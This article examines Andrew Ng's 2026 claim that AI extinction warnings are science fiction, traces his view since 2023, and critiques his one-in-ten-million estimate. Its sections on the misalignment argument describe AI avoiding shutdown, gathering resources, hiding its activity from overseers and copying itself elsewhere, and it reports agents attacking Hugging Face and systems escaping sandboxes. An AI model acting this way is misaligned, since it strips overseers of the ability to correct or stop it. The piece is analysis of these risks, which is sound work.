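# Andrew Ng's claim that AI extinction warnings are science fiction

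## What did Andrew Ng say, and what was he answering?

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who helped start Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and the online education company Coursera. He is also among the best-known critics of the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. In a Bloomberg TV interview on 17 September 2026, he called such fears "much more science fiction than science" and attributed the latest round to public relations. Nine days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and senior researchers still working there had backed him.

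Reporters used both "extinction" and "existential" to describe the risk Ng was rejecting. Extinction risk is the chance that something kills every human being. Existential risk also includes outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control over their future, so someone could think extinction very unlikely and still worry a good deal about existential risk.

### The interview

Asianet Newsable and Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, both quote the interview briefly and paraphrase the rest. Ng said he had been "quite dismayed over the past two weeks" and that "this wave of PR has kicked up again, for probably similar purposes". The only other quotations are the line about science fiction and the phrase "practical engineering problems", which he wanted the industry to work on.

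The explanation of those "similar purposes" comes from reporters' paraphrases. Asianet Newsable reports that Ng suggested the technology industry had earlier played up catastrophic scenarios partly to influence regulation and partly for publicity. Constantin gives the same two motives but omits "partly". The reporters also paraphrase Ng's concession that AI carries real risks, including cybersecurity risks, and his call for better testing and safeguards.

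The headline on Constantin's article is a little stronger than the quotation under it, but it is a fair account of what Ng thinks. In the quotation, "much more science fiction than science" leaves room for some science, and "probably" marks the charge about motives as a guess. Those hedges matter little, because Ng has been blunter elsewhere. Constantin notes that he told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that at a conference in New Delhi on 22 October 2026, he said it was "a ridiculous statement" for a business to claim it could wipe out humanity, because "technology just doesn't work that way".

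Ng concedes that current AI systems have problems. In New Delhi he spoke of "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems". He also gave OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, some credit for taking security more seriously after its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. So he and the people he criticises agree that current systems misbehave and need work, but they disagree about how bad the misbehaviour could get and why anyone would say in public that it could end in extinction.

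### Ng's background

Ng helped build the kind of technology that the warnings concern. In about 2012 he was part of a Google Brain project known as the "Cat Paper". For three days the team fed a neural network millions of images from YouTube videos, none of them labelled, and afterwards it could pick out cats in new pictures. OODA Loop's *Andrew Ng* (2023) counts this among the foundations of later advances in AI. Around the same time Ng, then a Stanford professor, put a machine-learning course online, open to anyone, and its popularity led him and his colleague Daphne Koller to found Coursera. He later became chief scientist of the AI group at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and he co-founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

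Ng also knows two of the men on the other side of the debate. He taught machine learning at Stanford to Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, as SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports. Constantin adds that Ng worked with both Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, earlier in their careers.

Ng has his own business interests in this debate. He builds and invests in AI start-ups, and he has long argued for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. When a Financial Times journalist visited his office in 2023, he turned off his laptop's WiFi and ran a model from the French company Mistral on the laptop itself. A rule against publishing powerful models would end this kind of use, and it could raise costs for young companies that prefer not to rent a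 model from a large one. These interests don't make him wrong, but he explains other people's views on AI risk by what they stand to gain, so it is fair to consider what he stands to gain too.

### The two weeks before

Two weeks before the interview was 3 September, a few days before Coxon resigned. The first notable warning after that date came on Sunday 6 September, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, "An Alien Mind". He wrote that results inside OpenAI had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, when AI models build improved versions of themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Pachocki called racing towards this risky. Pachocki favoured voluntary steps by the companies to slow down and binding rules for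 all of them.

Coxon's post followed on X on Tuesday 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. He said that staff at Anthropic understood how much was at stake, unlike staff at OpenAI, but felt they had to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly.

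In his most widely shared sentence, Coxon wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ...". He said this was not a marketing stunt, anticipating the reply Ng would give the following week. According to the long extracts in Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he also said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. His testimony counts against the idea that insiders are only pretending, but it does little to show whether they are right. Coxon thought that agreements between American labs had become more feasible, and that a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might prove necessary.

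Estimates of the post's reach grew by the day. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says it reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports over 110 million views, and Forlini (2026) reports over 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September. Views are the safer unit, since one person can view a post several times. All three figures are far higher than those for earlier posts. Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

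Lichtenberg (2026) collects those comparisons in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and doubts that Coxon had a better argument than his predecessors. Public opinion had since turned against data centres, which made people more receptive to the warning. Lichtenberg also points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a belief more plausible the more often they encounter it. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience isn't evidence for or against the warning. The audience's size does help explain Ng's dismay, because an opinion he had been disputing with other specialists for years was suddenly in front of senators. One of them, Bernie Sanders, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

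The episode carried weight because of a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself and not for the company, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Another colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

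Hubinger's estimate is his own, not Anthropic's, and it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he rated the risk from models available today as low. Nobody can count past cases of human extinction by AI, so a figure like his has to come from judgment or from a Fermi estimate, a rough figure reached by splitting a question into steps, guessing a number for each and multiplying them. Axios observes that people inside a lab can use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as it would hear a 10% chance of a plane crash. Still, the gap between Hubinger and Ng is too wide for loose usage to explain. Hubinger's figure of more than one in ten over a decade is at least a million times Ng's one in 10 million, which covers a full century.

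The heads of the companies spoke next. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay urging the industry to slow its improvement of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown a large group of agents pursuing aims nobody had given them. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed within hours. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who agreed.

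On Monday 14 September, three days before Ng's interview, Bilal Chughtai, a former research engineer at Google DeepMind, also warned that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that time to avoid this might be running out, according to Daily Maverick's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). He had left the company in July after working there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the full range of human mental work, though companies define it differently. Wu (2026), in *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*, reports that he remained optimistic about finding a safe way through and had joined BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people in AI safety. Another DeepMind researcher, Josh Engels, also resigned. He thought that advanced systems could do serious harm within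 five years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*.

Ng's phrase "this wave of PR" covers people in quite different positions. Coxon and Chughtai had already left the companies concerned. Hubinger and Marks were employees giving personal opinions, and some observers thought Hubinger's post was a communications blunder. A publicity motive is easiest to suspect in Amodei and Altman, who run businesses that were preparing to sell shares to the public. Yet Amodei's essay is the least apocalyptic of these documents. In it he warns that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that worse could follow if AI grew more powerful without guardrails. That would be a much larger disaster than Ng's concession about cybersecurity suggests, but far short of human extinction.

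### The argument he rejects

People in this debate use "doom" loosely for several different fears. One is misuse, in which a person or a state uses AI to design a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. Ng mainly scorns another fear, that an AI system itself could cause a disaster without anyone intending it. The argument for that fear has several steps, and any of them could be wrong.

They begin with how developers make these systems. Engineers train a modern AI model on large amounts of data, reward the behaviour they like and then test the result, rather than writing the model's aims into it line by line. The model may end up pursuing something other than what its makers intended, which is called misalignment. For instance, a model rewarded for passing tests may have learned to pass them by whatever means work, rather than to do the job well. Marks thinks researchers have no reliable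 way to rule this out, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

This is a nuisance in a weak system. The argument is that it becomes dangerous once a system can plan far ahead, because some intermediate steps are useful for almost any goal. An agent running a ten-year research programme cannot finish if somebody switches it off in the second year, and it will get further with more computers and money. Avoiding shutdown and gathering resources would therefore help it whatever its final goal was, with no malice or consciousness involved. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave a similar warning in September 2026, saying that an AI could derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people, even with no bad actor behind it.

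People would try to step in, as they do with ordinary software, which they can stop, repair and restart. The worry is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A system better than its overseers at planning, persuasion and computer security might hide what it was doing until they could no longer interfere, or copy itself to machines they did not know about. Recursive self-improvement makes this worse by shortening the time they have to notice.

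The last stage runs from loss of control to death. If nobody can stop a system, people survive only as long as its activities allow. It might kill them because they could still get in its way, or simply by diverting the land, energy and materials they depend on. This is the least developed part of the case in the public statements of September 2026. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that month, wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he would expect them to lose control of it permanently, and that then "most people could die". His "most" and "could" make this a weaker claim than the one Hubinger's figure is about. Someone who accepts every earlier stage has accepted an existential risk, but needs a further reason to expect that nobody would survive.

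Ng's remarks in New Delhi suggest where he disagrees with the argument above. He dismissed attempts to "ascribe AI with a soul" and compared AI to a hammer, which nobody blames when a person dents a wall with it. This partly fails as an objection, because the argument requires only a system that chooses its own steps towards an end, not one with a soul. AI agents already do this to some extent, and hammers do not. The comparison works better as a point about responsibility. Companies decide to build and run these agents, and Ng suspects that they would find "my rogue AI did it" a convenient excuse.

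Ng could draw a stronger objection from his talk of engineering. Every stage of the argument depends on developers failing to catch a fault while it is still small enough to fix. Ng expects them to keep finding and fixing faults, as OpenAI began doing after Hugging Face. Much of the dispute is about whether they could do so with a superintelligent system, which his opponents say might give no usable warning, or only one chance.

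### Five claims in one remark

Ng made several claims in his few sentences on television, and a reader can accept some and reject others. The strongest is that there is no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction. This is the plain meaning of "science fiction" and of his later remark that technology "just doesn't work that way". His critics can refute it without proving that extinction is likely, by describing a route to extinction in which each stage is plausible enough that a probability of one in 10 million looks far too low.

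Ng also alleged a commercial motive, most fully in New Delhi, where he named three rewards for alarming talk: free publicity, investors who conclude that the technology must be very powerful, and regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve established companies instead of the public. He said companies that have spent billions on training want governments to block the free models that compete with theirs. All of this could be true and the danger could still be real, just as burglary is real even though alarm companies profit from talk of it. Coxon and Hubinger could also be completely sincere and still be wrong in their forecast. Evidence about motive mostly affects how far to trust the people issuing the warnings, which matters more when they cite private knowledge, as Coxon did, than when they offer reasons anyone can check.

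The phrase "practical engineering problems" implies that repeated testing and repair will work for AI as it does for other technologies. Many of the people warning about AI do this kind of work themselves, so they are unlikely to object to the word "engineering". But they doubt that testing and repair will keep up with AI's capabilities. Amodei wants a slower pace so that repair has time to catch up.

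Ng's quoted words are less clear about timing, but calling something science fiction usually implies that it belongs to a remote future, if to any. Timing is a separate question from whether the misalignment argument is sound. The argument could be right at every step and still give little cause for worry in 2026 if superintelligence were a century away, and superintelligence could also arrive within a few years and be easy to control. Coxon and Hubinger take a position on both questions, and one gives the end of the decade as a timeframe while the other gives ten years. This makes them easier to prove wrong than someone who says only that the danger will come some day.

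Finally, Ng thinks the fear itself does damage. According to Asianet Newsable, he argued on Bloomberg TV that talk of extinction could distract from practical safety work. He had gone further in his newsletter, The Batch. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter that a blog reposted in December 2025, he repeats his view that exaggerated fears of AI "cause real harm". In an earlier Halloween letter on the same theme, he objects that licensing large models would hold back open-source development and slow innovation dramatically. Whether the warnings have such effects is a separate factual question from whether they are true. Even a well-founded warning can produce bad laws or needless despair, and neglected safety work might get funded because of a mistaken one.

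## How has his view developed since 2023?

Ng was already a sceptic when the extinction debate reached a mass audience in the spring of 2023. An open letter had asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and Ng recorded a conversation about it with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, the editor introduces both men as highly sceptical of the pause and of "AI doomerism" in general. But a few weeks later, Ng asked the other side to explain the danger to him.

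### June 2023: "I don't get it"

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and LeCun.

Ng first responded in a video on Twitter. He said, "I have to admit, I don't get it," and asked his followers for their thoughts, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*. He expanded on this in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), a letter in his 7 June newsletter. He struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction", but he respected Hinton and Bengio and felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind". He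 promised to talk to people who had thought about the danger and report what he learned.

He was perhaps less open-minded than that suggests, since every commentator he went on to cite agreed with him. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thinks doom talk distracts from harms such as discrimination and surveillance. He also cited the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's point that new technologies regularly set off moral panics, such as the fear that elevators caused brain fever, but noted that the AI panic had "buy-in from prominent scientists". He was suspicious of motives too, writing that regulators who spend their time keeping AI away from nuclear weapons have less time for rules on privacy and competition that would inconvenience technology companies.

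Ng did talk to Hinton that June. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* describes a conversation mostly about how AI researchers might come to agree. Both men wanted a consensus on the main threats, like the one climate scientists have reached on warming. Hinton's reason was that policymakers will ask researchers for technical advice, and when researchers disagree, anyone can pick the opinion that suits them.

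Ng and Hinton also discussed whether chatbots understand what they are saying, and agreed that they do to some extent. Ng explained why in an August letter, *Does AI Understand the World?*. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it that there was a board or what the rules were. The model learned to predict moves fairly well, and the researchers found a representation of the current position and the legal moves in its internal activity. Ng concluded that such models build a picture of the world and to some extent understand it. So he can't dismiss Hinton's fears on the ground that language models merely parrot their training text, as some other sceptics do. He disagrees with Hinton about what these systems could go on to do.

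### October 2023: the report and the quarrel

In The Batch (2023) on 25 October, Ng reported that the people he had sought out worried that somebody might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI system might inadvertently wipe out humanity, as humans have done to other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He thought they amounted to "it could happen", which he could no more disprove than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to kill everyone.

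His complaint is partly fair, because nobody can test a warning if the people giving it won't describe the danger. But he named none of the people he had spoken to and described their scenarios in a single sentence, so a reader can't tell whether he had heard the strongest version of their case. He also left out the point about AI avoiding shutdown, which is central to the misalignment argument. The comparison with aliens favors his side too much, because nobody has evidence that the aliens exist, whereas several companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people.

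In the same letter, Ng wrote that he did not doubt many worried people were sincere. He thought others stood to gain speaking fees, donations or campaign contributions, and that some lobbyists for large companies wanted governments to require licences for large models.

He was much blunter in an interview with the Australian Financial Review a few days later. SiliconANGLE quotes him calling licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" and saying that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* reports that he accused them of "lying" about some risks. LeCun, who agreed with Ng about extinction, said he had not used the word "lying" himself and thought some industry leaders were genuinely worried but mistaken.

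Ng had also changed his view of the motive behind the warnings. In June he had suggested that talk of extinction helped technology companies escape regulation, but now he was saying that it helped them obtain it. Both could be true, since a company might welcome a licensing scheme it can afford and still fear an antitrust case. But if such talk can help a company whether it wants more rules or fewer, the talk alone is weak evidence of what the company wants.

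Hinton replied publicly on 31 October. He described Ng's position as the claim that extinction risk was "a big-tech conspiracy", and offered himself as "a data point that does not fit", having left Google that May to speak freely about the threat. His departure is good evidence against the view that the fear comes only from companies with something to sell, but weaker evidence against the claim that some companies exploit a fear other people hold honestly. Ng's letter of 25 October was closer to the second claim, though his newspaper interview made Hinton's reading a natural one. The two remained friends, and Ng posted a photograph of himself at a party for Hinton's retirement from Google.

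### From puzzlement to diagnosis

In June 2023 Ng said he couldn't see how AI might cause human extinction. By December he was willing to estimate the odds, and told a US Senate forum they were one in 10 million. Constantin reports that he also accused large companies of hyping fear to win rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new entrants.

In 2024, Ng thought his side was losing. He wrote in a letter in The Batch that businesses and individuals had spent the previous year telling governments and the media that AI was scary and might lead to extinction, and that "unfortunately they succeeded."

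Later that year he tried to explain why well-informed people would believe warnings of AI doom. His letter *The Psychology of AI Doom* appeared in The Batch (2024) on 30 October 2024, and a blog reposted it in December 2025. In it he describes scenarios of AI taking over as "based less on science than science fiction". He used almost the same phrase on Bloomberg TV nearly two years later.

*The Psychology of AI Doom* attributes warnings about AI to financial incentives and to a psychological process. Ng describes people who make a mild statement about the dangers of AI and receive attention or praise for it, which encourages them to say something stronger. After a few rounds, commitment and consistency bias makes them feel bound to stand by what they have already said. Somebody could go through this process sincerely, without ever lying. The same process could also affect a sceptic like Ng,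 who had by then spent more than a year telling AI developers, a receptive audience for the message, that their work would not end the world.

He may have sensed the difficulty. Towards the end of the letter he concedes that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", and says he would rather argue about a policy's effects than about its supporters. He has not always kept to that since, though he tends to accuse companies and groups rather than individuals.

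### 2026: a victory declared too early

By the spring of 2026, Ng thought he had won the argument over extinction. In late March, the week the White House proposed a national framework for AI legislation, he published *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He wrote that "doomsayers" had pushed the extinction argument a couple of years earlier and that "fortunately our community beat it back". As evidence, he cited a British group's study of which messages alarm the public about AI, in which warnings of extinction had done poorly.

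He also distinguished more clearly than before between people he disagrees with and people he distrusts. If someone sincerely fears that AI may lead to human extinction, he wrote, "I respect their intellectual honesty, even if I deeply disagree with their position". He objected to organisations that survey the public to find which messages will turn it against AI, and to the lobbyists, politicians and companies that then spread those messages. He judges critics partly by whether their position stays consistent or shifts to whatever works. Hinton does well by that standard, having given much the same warning since 2023.

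Ng was more confident still in his 8 May letter about employment in The Batch (2026). He predicted that there would be no "AI jobpocalypse" and hoped that stories of mass unemployment would "start to lose their teeth (much like fears of AI-driven human extinction have)". Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September.

Ng's forecast about public opinion was wrong. Between 2024 and May 2026 he went from thinking that the fear of AI extinction had taken hold to thinking that it had faded, and in September he was dismayed to see it return. None of this seems to have changed his view that the argument itself is poor.

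The subject showed signs of coming back before September. Ng, Hinton and Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher behind the image database ImageNet, shared a stage at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in early August. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, reports that Hinton called it "scary" that AI systems had escaped from sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test them. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently published reports on such incidents. Hinton also described University of Toronto research on a computer worm that uses a language model and looks for new security flaws as it spreads, instead of looking for the same flaw on every machine as an ordinary worm does.

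Ng acknowledged that a model trained on the public internet may become good at many things, from school exams to cyberattacks. But he objected to talk of generative AI as "a separate species that could take over the world". He again blamed the leading labs, which he said were lobbying for laws against open-weight models after warning of extinction and mass job losses.

Hinton's answer on motives had changed a little since 2023. He now granted that fearmongering and financial incentives played a part, but he thought that companies' interests lay mostly in avoiding regulation. "All industries would like not to be regulated," he said, giving tobacco as an example. The companies liked to present AI development as an accelerator and regulation as the brakes, whereas he thought of regulation as the steering wheel.

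### What has moved

Ng's conclusion has not changed, but he now states it more strongly. In June 2023 he said he could not see how AI would cause extinction. That described his own understanding and left open the possibility that someone could show him how. His New Delhi remark about how technology works is a claim about the world, so it needs more support than the fact that he has not been persuaded.

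The risks he does accept have changed more. In June 2023 he listed bias, unfairness, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power. He did not list cybersecurity, although his newsletter covered AI-assisted crime that October in an article separate from his letter. By autumn 2026 cybersecurity and the behaviour of AI agents were among the first problems he mentioned. He became less worried about job displacement. In 2023 he told readers that he worried about it more than Andreessen did. By May 2026 he was calling predictions of large-scale unemployment "irresponsible and damaging". He still sympathised with people whose work AI was changing, but he now treated mass unemployment much as he treated extinction, as a story that helps AI companies make their products sound powerful.

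In 2023 Ng complained that people worried about extinction were too vague. By October 2026 they could point to particular events, above all the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Speaking in New Delhi, Ng said he thought the details of the attack showed only "engineering problems to be solved", according to NDTV Profit (2026), and he compared the work ahead to the long effort that made flying safe. The attack is a specific example of agents doing harm that nobody had asked them to do, which is an early stage of the argument he had found too vague to assess, though an attack on a website is still a long way from human extinction. He has not said what sort of incident would make him reconsider.

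Ng's remarks in New Delhi seem to be his most recent public statement on extinction as of early December 2026. He does not appear to have changed his position since then, or to have published a detailed reply to Hubinger or Coxon.

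## Is his one-in-ten-million estimate sound?

Ng seems to have estimated the probability of human extinction by AI only once, for a US Senate forum on the risks of AI on 6 December 2023. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he multiplied three guesses and arrived at one in 10 million over 100 years. He does not appear to have revised the figure since. Constantin still used it in September 2026, and NDTV Profit's account of Ng's New Delhi talk the following month gives no new one.

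### The calculation

Ng recommended that the senators use Fermi estimates to tell real AI risks from imaginary ones. His example was a single scenario in which an AI system takes over and everyone dies within a century.

The story starts with one of the world's top AI systems going rogue and picking, deliberately or by accident, a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng imagined an AI that is asked to reduce carbon emissions and decides the best way is to get rid of people. He put the chance at less than 0.1%, because he thought advanced systems in 2023 already knew that people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm. He also cited the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who thought AI had become very good at avoiding accidental harms.

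Next, the other leading AI systems have to fail to detect the rogue one, or fail to raise the alarm and stop it. Ng gave this a probability of less than 1%, because companies, universities and society were getting better at identifying AI risks. Finally, the rogue system has to gain the ability to kill everyone, perhaps by getting access to nuclear weapons or by manipulating people into using them. Ng thought that killing every human within a century would probably mean making the Earth uninhabitable. He expected this to be very hard even for a future AI, given the safeguards around tools that could do it, and again put the probability at less than 1%.

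Multiplying 0.001 by 0.01 by 0.01 gives 0.0000001, or one in 10 million. Ng noted that at that rate, the expected wait for AI to cause human extinction in this way is about a billion years.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said it was meant to show how to build such an estimate, not to give a definitive answer. He admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable, including that the dangerous AI would be one of the top systems, but said he believed the risk was "vanishingly small" regardless. It would therefore be unfair to hold him to the exact number. His reasons for each step still deserve scrutiny, because they are the most detailed case he has made for his belief.

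### If one step has already happened

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if each one takes the earlier steps as given. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Ng's wording more or less assumes that a rogue AI already exists, since he asks whether other systems would catch "the rogue actor" and whether "this rogue AI system" would gain the means to kill. But his reasons describe the world as it looked to him in 2023, when no leading system had adopted the goal of killing everyone, or a goal that required it. He needs to imagine a world in which a leading company has trained and tested a system with such a goal and its own staff have not noticed. That would be strong evidence that people were worse at spotting dangerous AI than Ng supposed. The other leading systems would probably have been trained in similar ways, so they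 might share the fault. And a system that had got past all of them would be unusually good at deception, which would also help it get past the guards on a weapon.

Suppose, then, that the chance of escaping notice is 30%, and the chance of gaining the means to kill everyone is also 30%. With Ng's 0.1% for going rogue, the total is about one in 11,000, which is 900 times his result. Someone who accepts both 30% figures but puts the chance of a top system going rogue at 10% gets 10% × 30% × 30%, or 0.9%, which is 90,000 times his result. A factor of 900 in that difference comes from the way the steps depend on each other, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from disagreeing with Ng about how likely a system is to go rogue.

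None of these replacement figures is a measurement either. Ng could defend a low figure for escaping notice by pointing out that many AI systems would be watching. Bengio (2023), one of his opponents, used a similar idea in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, when he suggested to the same forum that democracies fund several non-profit AI labs so that if one system went rogue, the others could help defend humanity. But governments would have to build the defence Bengio described, while Ng assumes in his 1% figure that something equally effective will exist anyway.

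Ng also doesn't make clear how many systems his 0.1% covers. If it applies separately to each of 100 successive top systems, the chance that at least one goes rogue is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. With his figures for the other two steps, the total rises to roughly one in 105,000. His phrase "one of the world's top AI systems" suggests that he meant the 0.1% to cover all of them for the whole century. In that case, with 100 systems, each could have no more than about a one in 100,000 chance of going rogue. The good behavior of chatbots in 2023 is weak evidence that systems nobody had yet designed would be that reliable.

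The 9.5% figure depends on each system failing independently of the others. Systems trained in similar ways would tend to fail together, which makes a failure less likely in any given century. But when one system did fail, the others would be less likely to raise the alarm.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that AI could kill everyone, calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy." A wiki entry with that title on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of the six. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have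 given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Whatever had helped him pass four stages was likely to help him pass the other two.

jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a blog post, quotes Yudkowsky's list of the mistakes involved. People forget to assume that the earlier stages have already happened, or find it hard to imagine how much that would change their minds. They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. They also shy away from extreme probabilities, so if they split any event into enough stages and give each a middling figure, they can make almost anything look improbable.

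Ng's estimate is open to the objections about earlier stages and ways around a stage, but not to the one about middling figures. His answer is tiny because he openly gave each stage a tiny probability. With only three stages, a preference for middling figures would make the estimate too high rather than too low. Someone who put 30% on each stage because they had no idea would get an alarming 2.7%.

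Yudkowsky thinks people should abandon the method altogether. jefftk disagrees. Yudkowsky had cited his post estimating the odds that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, would work as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. jefftk replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and that he could see only one realistic path to revival. He added that businesses often use the same method to predict how many people will complete every step of a process, and that it works much better for them than guessing the total. He is right that the method can be useful, and Ng deserves credit for showing his steps. People who refuse to split a question into steps still have to guess the answer, and nobody can see which assumptions their guess depends on.

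### Other routes to the same end

jefftk's defence that there was only one realistic path isn't available to Ng. His calculation covers one kind of takeover by a rogue AI. In the same statement he lists AI-designed bioweapons and AI-assisted cyberattacks as separate dangers, and gives no probability for either. So when Constantin reports one in 10 million as his odds of AI causing human extinction, that is broader than what he calculated. When risks are small, the chances of separate routes roughly add up. If bioweapons made with AI had a one in 100,000 chance of ending humanity, the total would be about 100 times Ng's figure, even if he were exactly right about takeover.

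Ng gave reasons for thinking the bioweapon danger small. He wrote that ChatGPT can tell somebody how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard. Making and spreading a disease likewise takes laboratory work and a long series of experiments, and most of the biologists he had asked thought it would stay difficult with AI's help. He also expected a warning, because well-funded drug companies would be producing cheap new cures before a terrorist group could make a weapon. This is a reasonable argument about who would get the capability first, but it is less reassuring if the dangerous party is a state, or an AI system with access to a drug company's equipment.

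People could also lose control of AI without a system adopting the kind of goal Ng describes. Bengio suggested that somebody might deliberately tell a powerful AI to put its own preservation first, and noted that some AI researchers have publicly said they would like machines to replace humanity. He also described organisations gradually handing decisions to AI because their competitors were doing it, until people had very little oversight left.

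Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, notes that humans have driven many other species to extinction without any hostility towards them, because human goals conflicted with their interests. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Bourgon thought extinction the most likely outcome if developers built such AI before solving alignment, a view almost opposite to Ng's. One could stretch Ng's phrase "a goal that involves wiping out humanity" to cover an AI that kills people as a side effect, but his example is an AI that chooses mass murder as a way to address climate change. That makes the first step towards extinction seem stranger, and so less likely, than the one his opponents have in mind.

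### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very small estimates have another weakness, which would remain even if Ng had chosen better steps. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when experts calculate the chance of a disaster, they give the chance that it will happen if their argument is sound. The argument may not be sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

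P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader's probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed.

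Suppose there is a 1% chance that Ng's argument is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of human extinction within a century if it is. The possibility of error alone then adds one in 10,000 to the risk. That is 1,000 times his estimate of one in 10 million, so his estimate barely affects the total.

A 1% chance of error seems too low for Ng's argument. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite hospital studies suggesting that staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even with lives at stake. Both fields have plenty of data and settled methods, whereas Ng was reasoning in a few paragraphs about machines that didn't exist, from assumptions he called debatable. Ord and colleagues suggest checking an argument's calculations, model and background theory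 separately for errors. Ng's multiplication is correct. His model is more doubtful because it includes only one route, with three steps. The theory behind it, that a system that knows what people want will act accordingly, is also more doubtful.

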